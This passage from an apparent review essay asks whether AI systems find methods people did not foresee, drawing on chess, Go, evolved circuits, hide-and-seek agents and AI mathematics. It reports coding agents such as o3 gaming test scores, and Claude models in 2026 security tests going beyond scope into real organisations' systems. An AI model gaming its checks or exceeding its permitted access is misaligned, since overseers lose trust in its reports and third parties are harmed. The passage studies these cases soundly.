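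Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching. Some were already known to people, and others applied to only one position. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for them about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

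The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each got puzzles for three or four concepts, 13 in total. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results got better on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

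In one puzzle, the grandmaster's idea and AlphaZero's looked almost the same. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, this let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move.

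The study tested only four grandmasters, a very small sample, though there are few world champions to recruit. It also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have started looking for strange moves after seeing a dozen strange solutions. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles. Because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, the study doesn't show whether AlphaZero also has ideas that no human could learn.

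Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found some indirect evidence of such ideas in another network, which plays chess at grandmaster level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they could identify familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may represent chess in ways that people have no words for, or they may just discard information that is no longer useful once the network is close to choosing a move.

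The evidence from Go covers far more people. Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a Go program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen. A move's score is 100 minus that drop in percentage points, so a three-point drop scores 97. The average score barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2016 and 2017.

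They also looked at novel moves, the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. Before AI, these moves scored about 0.61 points lower than others. After AI, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, so the gap shrank to roughly 0.09. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

Professionals seem to have learned something general from the programs, beyond memorising their moves. When Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that has never occurred before. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

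The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Korean professionals who were in the army when the programs came out and had no access to them. They did not improve significantly, while their peers did. A weakness of all this research is that it relies on KataGo to evaluate play. If professionals came to share KataGo's mistakes, their scores would also rise, though a program that beats them all is unlikely to evaluate play badly.

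Together, chess and Go give fairly good evidence for unlisted methods. Professional Go players had strong incentives to improve but made little progress in 66 years, then learned a good deal within a few years of seeing better play. Finding the ideas was much harder for them than learning them. That is encouraging for anyone who has to review a machine's plans, but these players had years to study examples, while Lee had only one game.

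### Weak programs that beat strong ones

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs were poor Go players by ordinary standards. They won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of their groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to its ring until it was too late to save it, a mistake that a competent human would avoid.

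When KataGo played without looking ahead, the attacker won all 1,048 games. When KataGo took 4,096 search steps before each move, which makes it vastly stronger than any human, the attacker still won 973 games out of 1,000. The Elo formula predicts that result for a player rated about 620 points higher, but the attacker wasn't generally better at Go. Elo ratings put all players on a single scale, so they predict results poorly when one player has found a weakness that the usual opponents never exploit.

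KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Against the retrained version, the same attacker won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo didn't search, and none of 400 when it searched moderately. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker a little more, and it began to win again. It used the same basic trick, but with the ring in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

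The contest continued for at least another year. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attacker won 65% of its games against the KataGo of December 2023. The developer retrained KataGo on more examples, and yet another attacker won 56% against the version of May 2024, even with 65,536 search steps per move. The retraining did not remove the weakness, but it made the attack harder to carry out, since the attackers had once won 97% against a KataGo that searched far less.

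Like a planner working from a list of threats, KataGo's developer trained the program against known attacks. Each round of training protected it against those attacks, but a slightly different one then succeeded. The new attacks came from a much weaker player, so a defender can be surprised in this way without facing a superior mind.

The result is mildly encouraging for people who hope to keep control of more capable machines, because it shows that a very strong program can have a blind spot that a weaker opponent can find. But the researchers found this one by training a program over a very large number of games against fixed copies of KataGo. An AI's makers could practise on copies in a similar way, but opponents who meet a capable agent for the first time and have only one attempt could not. Once the trick was public, expert human players used it to beat KataGo unaided, so this method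 too was easier to learn than to find.

### How large a handicap skill can overcome

The prisoner in the stories has almost no resources, and none of the authors says how large a disadvantage cleverness can overcome. Handicap chess measures this for one kind of disadvantage. The stronger player gives odds by starting without a piece, and the score shows whether greater skill made up for the missing piece.

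Volunteers developed Leela Chess Zero, a free program modeled on AlphaZero. An ordinary strong program is badly suited to giving odds because it assumes that the opponent will reply perfectly. If it starts without a rook, every move loses to perfect play, so it has little reason to prefer one to another. The volunteers therefore trained special networks for handicap games. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains their style with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option a third of the time can't be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. In odds games, Leela gives up some of that safety to play moves that a perfect opponent could punish but people usually don't.

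The first big success came in 2024, when Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games, with two draws, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports the results of a similar match against Awonder Liang and announces a slower-paced one against Benjamin. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, drew a very fast match in which Leela started without its queen, but he lost at both knight and rook odds, according to Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the odds-playing versions of Leela on his home computers.

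The table gives Leela's score in these matches and in two later events. Times are for each player, with the seconds added after every move.

| Leela gives | Time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Awonder Liang | 8 out of 10 |
| Knight | Slower games | Awonder Liang | 1.5 out of 4 |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | 14 out of 16 |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 out of 18 |
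| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players in Jerusalem, rated 1900–2463 | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Felix Xie | 32 out of 57 |
| Queen for a knight | Mostly 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong | 14 out of 34 |

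Human players do much better against Leela when they have more time. Liang didn't win any of his ten fastest games but came out ahead in the four slower ones, and Benjamin won his match with an hour per game. Both samples are small, and the volunteers improved Leela considerably soon after Benjamin's match.

The games Leela played without a rook give a better measurement. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in November 2025 where people had 90 minutes each and Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over its opponents, whose average rating was 2166, which puts Leela without a rook at 2321. The same calculation gives 2909 for fast games against top grandmasters. Leela had little time to think in either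 setting, so the difference of nearly 600 points mostly reflects how much the extra time helped the humans.

Even with that time, they had to play extremely well. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90–92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. The five who won simplified the game into an ending they knew how to win. Tegmark's children do something similar when they refuse to bring the power tools. A side with the advantage can often protect it by avoiding situations that its opponent understands better.

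The most recent results are from March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Titled players, including several grandmasters, then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finished with a winning score, and even he lost more games than he won on his first day. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves.

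Chess players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so each side starts with 39 points. Without a rook, Leela has 34, or 87% of its opponent's total. In the queen-for-knight games it has 30 to its opponent's 36, or 83%. Kaufman thinks this count is misleading at the start of a game, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the handicap. Superior skill has overcome a shortfall of roughly a sixth against strong grandmasters in fast games, and a somewhat smaller one against good players with plenty of time. A player with only a king can't win at all, and a prisoner has far less than five-sixths of the guards' resources.

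Leela's wins at a handicap also depend on its opponents playing without help. Kaufman refused the prize to anyone he suspected of using a chess program, since an ordinary player with an extra rook and Stockfish would beat Leela easily. The results are therefore most relevant to a conflict in which people have no comparable machines on their side, but Barak and Edelman expect that people would have some.

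### What a board game leaves out

A chess player usually has only a few dozen legal moves to choose from, and both sides can list them all. Neither side can add a piece, bribe the referee or use anything outside the board. A game can therefore surprise people with a plan or with a move they thought was bad, but never with a kind of action they didn't know existed. Chess has no equivalent of Tegmark's fishing rod. If an AI's most dangerous methods would be kinds of action unknown to people, games provide little evidence about how often it would find them.

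The fixed rules also make learning far easier than in other fields. AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing itself millions of times because a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one. An AI that practised running a company or making a drug in a simulation would also learn from any errors its designers had built in, so the methods it learned might not work in the real world.

The goal in a game is equally clear. Every game ends with a definite result, which the program can use to work out which choices helped. Most goals outside games are vaguer, and some take years to judge. An agent with a vague goal might do worse than its skill at chess would suggest, and its makers might disagree about whether it had succeeded.

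Some of these differences would help an AI and others would hinder it. An open list of actions gives a clever agent more ways to surprise people, but uncertain rules and slow feedback make surprises harder to find and test. We therefore can't infer from Leela's record whether an AI's chance of winning a real-world conflict is high or low. Even within chess, Leela's strength when playing without a particular rook ranges from that of a modest master to that of a top grandmaster, depending on how long its opponents have to think.

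## Surprising results from automated search and trained agents

A program working outside the fixed rules of a board game can find a kind of action that nobody had listed. Engineers who let computers search for designs have seen this since at least the 1990s. Their programs were very simple, so it can take very little intelligence to find a surprising method.

The usual technique is an *evolutionary algorithm*. The program starts with a set of random designs, then tests and scores each one. It makes a new set, mostly by copying designs that scored well, mixing parts of them and changing a few details at random. The program contains no theory of why any design works. Over thousands of rounds, it keeps whatever raises the score, including designs that no engineer would have considered.

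This works only if the score rises in small steps as designs improve. If every imperfect design scored zero, the search would be like guessing a random fifty-digit number.

### A circuit that engineers could not fully explain

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip made of simple logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

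This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson didn't provide one. The search could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. Each cell there reacts within five billionths of a second, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each design, which allows about 10⁵⁴² possibilities. The program tested 50 designs per generation for 5,000 generations, or 250,000 in all. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated roughly

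score = | average output during the low tone − average output during the high tone |

An earlier version of the score, which measured only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. The new one rewarded even a slight difference in output between the tones.

The best design in the first generation produced a constant five volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best design mostly copied the input to the output. By generation 2,800, the output was nearly right, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson writes that some of the intermediate signals would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

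To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as he could at constant values without affecting the result. Only 32 of the 100 were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work worse, in one case much worse. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

Later tests explained more of the circuit but not all of it. The circuit appears to be inactive while the input is high, but within 200 billionths of a second of the input falling, it has responded to how long the high period lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The timing seems to depend on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, which is a small unintended ability to store charge. The cells with no connection to the output lie beside wires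 where tiny delays matter, and they probably alter those delays slightly.

This is close to an unrecognisable method. An engineer who read the diagram beforehand as ordinary digital logic would have had no reason to expect the circuit to work. Like the householder with the air conditioner, the engineer could be convinced by seeing it run.

Human designers were unlikely to find such a circuit because they avoid designs they can't analyse. Thompson explains that they divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect each other, because nobody could solve the equations for everything happening in the chip at once. The algorithm could measure what the chip did instead of solving those equations.

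The method was also fragile, since a method that depends on facts its users don't know can fail when those facts change. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the search, but it began to make mistakes when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

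### An oscillator that was a radio

Thompson's search solved the problem he had set, but *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that sometimes solved a different problem from the one it was given. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second using ten transistors and no capacitors, the components that normally provide the timing. The program could connect the transistors in almost any way through a board of electronic switches.

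A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so rewarding only oscillation would have given the search nothing to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

score = *a* + *k* · (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) · (*f*ₜₐᵣ − |*f*ₜₐᵣ − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, *f* is the average frequency and *f*ₜₐᵣ is the target. The lowest and highest of 20 readings, *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ, show how steady the frequency was. All 20 readings took only two thousandths of a second.

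Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But when the researchers used an oscilloscope, they found that some other high-scoring circuits were not oscillating stably. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals stayed steady enough for two thousandths of a second to earn a good score, and the formula did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

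A radio needs an aerial, and the search had used the metal tracks on the circuit board as one. The researchers also found that many circuits that failed to oscillate were extremely sensitive to their surroundings. Holding a hand near one of them raised its output voltage.

Layzell had foreseen part of this problem. He set the lower limit at 60 Hz so that the equipment would not register the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply as oscillation, but he did not anticipate signals from the computers.

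He also found that some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as part of their connection to earth. Others stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These results support Arbital's caution that every computer sits inside the real world. The search had access to the switches, the board, the test equipment and any signals in the air, although the designers thought they were searching only arrangements of ten transistors.

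A program that couldn't hold a conversation or plan its next step found things that trained engineers had missed, so a surprising result alone doesn't show that a system is more intelligent than people.

The circuits support two steps of the argument about superintelligence. They show that even a small piece of hardware built by people can work in ways that experts don't know about, and that a search can find some of them. A more intelligent searcher would presumably find more with the same equipment. But Thompson's program succeeded because it could run 250,000 physical tests. An agent that could only read the chip's manual would have had no obvious way to learn about its stray capacitance.

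### Simulated creatures and hide-and-seek

Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation could not have produced their radio, because programmers simulate only the influences they think are relevant. A radio can't emerge in a simulation that leaves out radio waves. But a simulation can still surprise its programmers, because they often don't know everything that their own rules allow.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

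Another story comes from a class competition at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player won by choosing extremely distant squares. Its opponents' programs crashed when they ran out of memory trying to represent a board large enough to include those squares.

Some of the surprising results were useful. Researchers ran an automated search for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They expected every gait to need some foot contact, but the search found one that needed none, in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

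OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment produced similar surprises from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. Bowen Baker and colleagues put two teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when the seekers could see none of them, and the seekers earned one when they could see any hider. Neither team earned a reward for using the objects.

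Over hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders began locking the ramps in place beforehand. The researchers might have predicted these strategies, but they didn't predict that the seekers would climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along while holding a box, even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box.

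Riding a box is an unlisted method, since anyone who sees it once understands it. The researchers had written the rule that allowed it but hadn't noticed that agents could use the rule this way. The result doesn't show much about intelligence, because the agents needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

### Designs for physics experiments

The creatures and the hide-and-seek agents mostly exploited details of simulations that nobody cared about. A program would be more impressive if it found a better method in a field where experts had tried hard to find one. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari reported such results in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025).

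Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure these waves by splitting a laser beam, sending each half down a four-kilometre arm and comparing the two halves when they return. Physicists have spent decades improving this design and planning its successors.

Krenn and colleagues gave their program a large, flexible arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. The program adjusted the parts' properties to increase the simulated sensitivity, then removed the parts that contributed nothing. It calculates which small adjustments will help, which is more efficient than making random changes, but it has no general understanding of physics.

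The researchers published 50 designs that beat a leading plan for a next-generation detector under realistic constraints. The best could increase the volume of space in which certain events are detectable by a factor of 50. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so such a detector could detect them about 3.7 times as far away. These results are calculated, and nobody has built any of the detectors.

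Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the program's first outputs were almost incomprehensible and had none of the symmetry a human designer would look for. After months of work, his team understood one of the tricks. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the sensor, which reduced quantum noise. Russian physicists had worked out the relevant theory decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment.

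This is good evidence that a program can find unlisted methods in a serious field. The physicists set the goal and built the program to pursue it, so only the method was unforeseen. Understanding the method took experts months of effort, much more than understanding box riding did. Yet part of what the program found was already in the scientific literature. People can know a fact for decades without seeing how to use it, so an AI might surprise its makers even if it discovered no new laws of nature.

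### Coding agents that game their tests

Agents that write software can run their own code and often see how it will be tested. This gives them many opportunities for specification gaming, and researchers have measured how often they do it.

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that instead. METR asked o3 ten times whether such an approach matched what the user wanted, and its answer was no each time.

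*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures such behaviour more cleanly by changing the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions always fails, so any agent that passes must have gamed the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. The figure is high partly because the tasks left no honest way to pass, and it is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 games tests in everyday programming.

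These agents surprised people mainly by pursuing a passing score when the developers wanted working software. Their methods were mostly familiar to any programmer, and some resemble methods that blind search had found years before. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program for repairing software, whose repairs were scored by comparing the output with a file of correct answers. One repair deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no differences. Another, meant to fix a faulty sorting program, always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

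The aim was also sometimes at least partly foreseen, since researchers had known about specification gaming for decades. But they could not predict which task would lead to it or how often.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Models from several companies reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in through basic means.

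Some of these surprises arose partly because a model had access that its testers didn't know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. They had set up the test wrongly, so the model was connected to the internet, and it gained access to real companies' systems while doing roughly the kind of thing the test asked for.

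### Attacks that were faster but not new

If AI routinely gave people new methods, some would probably appear in cyberattacks. Attackers have strong incentives to find something that defenders haven't prepared for, and software gives them many ideas to try and a quick way to test them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It found that attackers were working faster and more persistently at low cost, but that none of the weaknesses or attacks were novel (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Organisations could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen by following established good practice.

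Johnson also reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the AI to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes, the AI had found and exploited a flaw of a very well-known type. The attack succeeded even though a defender could have listed the method years earlier.

Speed can make an old method much more dangerous. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's warning that a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". Karnofsky describes this kind of danger, in which AIs win by doing ordinary things in very large numbers.

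The finding leaves open the possibility that AI can discover new ways in. Many attackers were using cheap models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the best ones. They also had little reason to look for anything new while old weaknesses still worked.

A week later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a different result for the strongest models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network whose builders followed good security practice and, unlike in an earlier test, didn't deliberately include any route by which an attacker could take it over. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both found routes anyway and succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

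KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the network took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved it for about $168 of computing. Both successful models formed and tested hypotheses and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in such tests. Agents with fairly general abilities seem to have discovered unlisted methods here, so this result is better evidence about capable AI than Thompson's circuit is.

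This result has limits, because no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a set-up mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. A route that the builders had not planted may also combine techniques that security experts already know. The result therefore shows that the builders did not fully know their network, but not that the models used a kind of attack new to the field.

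### What collections of surprises leave out

Most of the famous cases reached the public because they were surprising. Researchers tell colleagues about the creature that fell over, but not about the hundreds that crawled slowly forward or did nothing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is more reliable than most collections, because the researchers involved supplied the accounts and the editors checked them. But these checks don't show how often such results occur.

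Suppose a book contains 100 true stories of surprising results. If researchers ran 1,000 experiments to get them, one experiment in ten gave a surprising result, but if they ran a million, the rate was only one in 10,000. A planner would want to know which rate was true but couldn't work it out from the book.

The same problem makes it hard to say whether more capable systems surprise people more often. Far more people now use AI agents than ever used evolutionary algorithms, and many of them publish odd results right away, so the number of reported surprises would grow even if each system had become more predictable.

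Counting all the runs helps, but people have to choose which runs to count. After finding its four cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. Anthropic had found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which it thought the model could have had internet access. That is one in 47,000, which is a better guide to how often this happens when a model has the opportunity, though the first search missed some relevant transcripts.

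Security records may have the opposite bias. The NCSC can only report attacks that somebody noticed. According to Martin, current AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, but an attack using an unfamiliar method might be harder to spot and so less likely to appear in the agency's count.

None of these figures measures how often a system uses a method its makers had not thought of. METR and Zhong and colleagues counted gamed scores, and Anthropic looked for unauthorised access, both of which can happen by familiar methods. To measure that, researchers would have to list every method they expected before running the system, then count how many successful runs used a method not on the list. Without such a list, people can easily judge an odd result in hindsight as either unforeseeable or obvious.

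## AI proofs in mathematics and computer science

Mathematics comes close to having such a list. Mathematicians publish their open problems, often say which answer they expect, and describe the approaches they have tried. When AI systems began solving famous problems in 2026, people could compare the solutions with expectations experts had already written down.

The results can be classified by whether experts expected the answer or the route to it, whether people already knew the ingredients, and whether experts could follow the proof once they had it. An unexpected proof that experts can follow is an unlisted method. A proof would be unrecognisable only if experts could study it and still not tell that it was right.

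### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a few numbers into equally many new ones using polynomials, which are formulas that only add, subtract and multiply. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how the map stretches space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, so anyone who roughly knows the input can recover it exactly from the output. The conjecture was that people could then recover the input from the output alone. This is easy to prove for maps of a single number, because only straight-line formulas such as 3*x* + 2 meet the condition. The general question had been open since 1939, according to Fortune (2026).

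On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three numbers, which he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it as a map from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
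- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the condition. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, with the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2. The three outputs are then

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Someone who sees only the output can't tell which of the three inputs produced it, so the conjecture is false.

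Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning in London, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz dated their independent computer check 20 July in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could be a polynomial of degree 18, which has 1,330 coefficients. All except the constant must be zero, which makes 1,329 conditions (Tao's post mistakenly gives 1,299). A general map of degree seven has only 360 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks it very unlikely that anyone could find one that meets all the conditions by brute force.

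Within two days of the announcement, Tao had also written up an explanation of why the map works. It starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, as in

*s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t* · (*s* − *t*/2) · (*s* + *t*/2)

Given only this cubic, you can't tell which factor was the linear expression and which two made up the quadratic. The three possibilities correspond to the three inputs above. But if you know roughly what the linear expression was, you can pick out the right factor, as long as it differs from the other two. So you can undo the multiplication if you start with a rough idea of the answer, but not otherwise, as a counterexample requires.

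The remaining step is to restrict the expressions so that the possible pairs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one restriction does this, but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it works.

The counterexample is clearly an unlisted method. People had proposed many flawed proofs of the conjecture over the decades, so at least some experts had expected it to be true. The counterexample relies mainly on the factoring of cubics, which mathematicians have understood for centuries. An expert could explain the idea soon after seeing the map, but we can't tell from the explanation how Claude found it.

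### Known tools in unexpected places

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2*n* such pairs, and a cleverer choice of spacing gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he expected that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) for all large enough *n*.

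In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. As the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains, the model showed that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs. Many people had written papers on the problem but made little progress.

The answer was the opposite of what Erdős had expected. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools used to reach it were not new, although their use on this problem appears to have been. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who studied the result for OpenAI, said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people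 without getting overwhelmed. If he is right, the model succeeded partly because it could keep working for longer, which makes it more like Vinge's fast mind than one that thinks differently.

People could also learn from the proof. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the proof's main technique a week later and disproved another major conjecture.

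OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October 2026, and some of them also combined known ideas in ways that surprised the people who knew those ideas best. One of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) is Roman Sauer, who has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer had been looking for new uses for the trick himself, so his surprise is good evidence that experts can miss methods that combine ideas they know well.

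### Supposed limits on algorithms

Computer scientists often can't prove that a problem is hard, so they assume it is and work out what follows. Two of their standard assumptions were about simple tasks. In 3SUM, a computer gets three lists of *n* whole numbers and has to find out whether three numbers, one from each list, add up to zero. It can do this in about *n*² steps by taking every pair from two of the lists and looking in the third for the number that cancels it. In *all-pairs shortest paths*, it has to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* towns, which takes about *n*³ steps by the textbook method. The assumptions were that no algorithm could lower either exponent, even slightly.

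Much other work depended on these assumptions. *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams) had shown that either shortest paths and a whole family of other problems all have faster algorithms, or none of them do. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues) still described the 3SUM assumption as central to its field and as a long-standing barrier.

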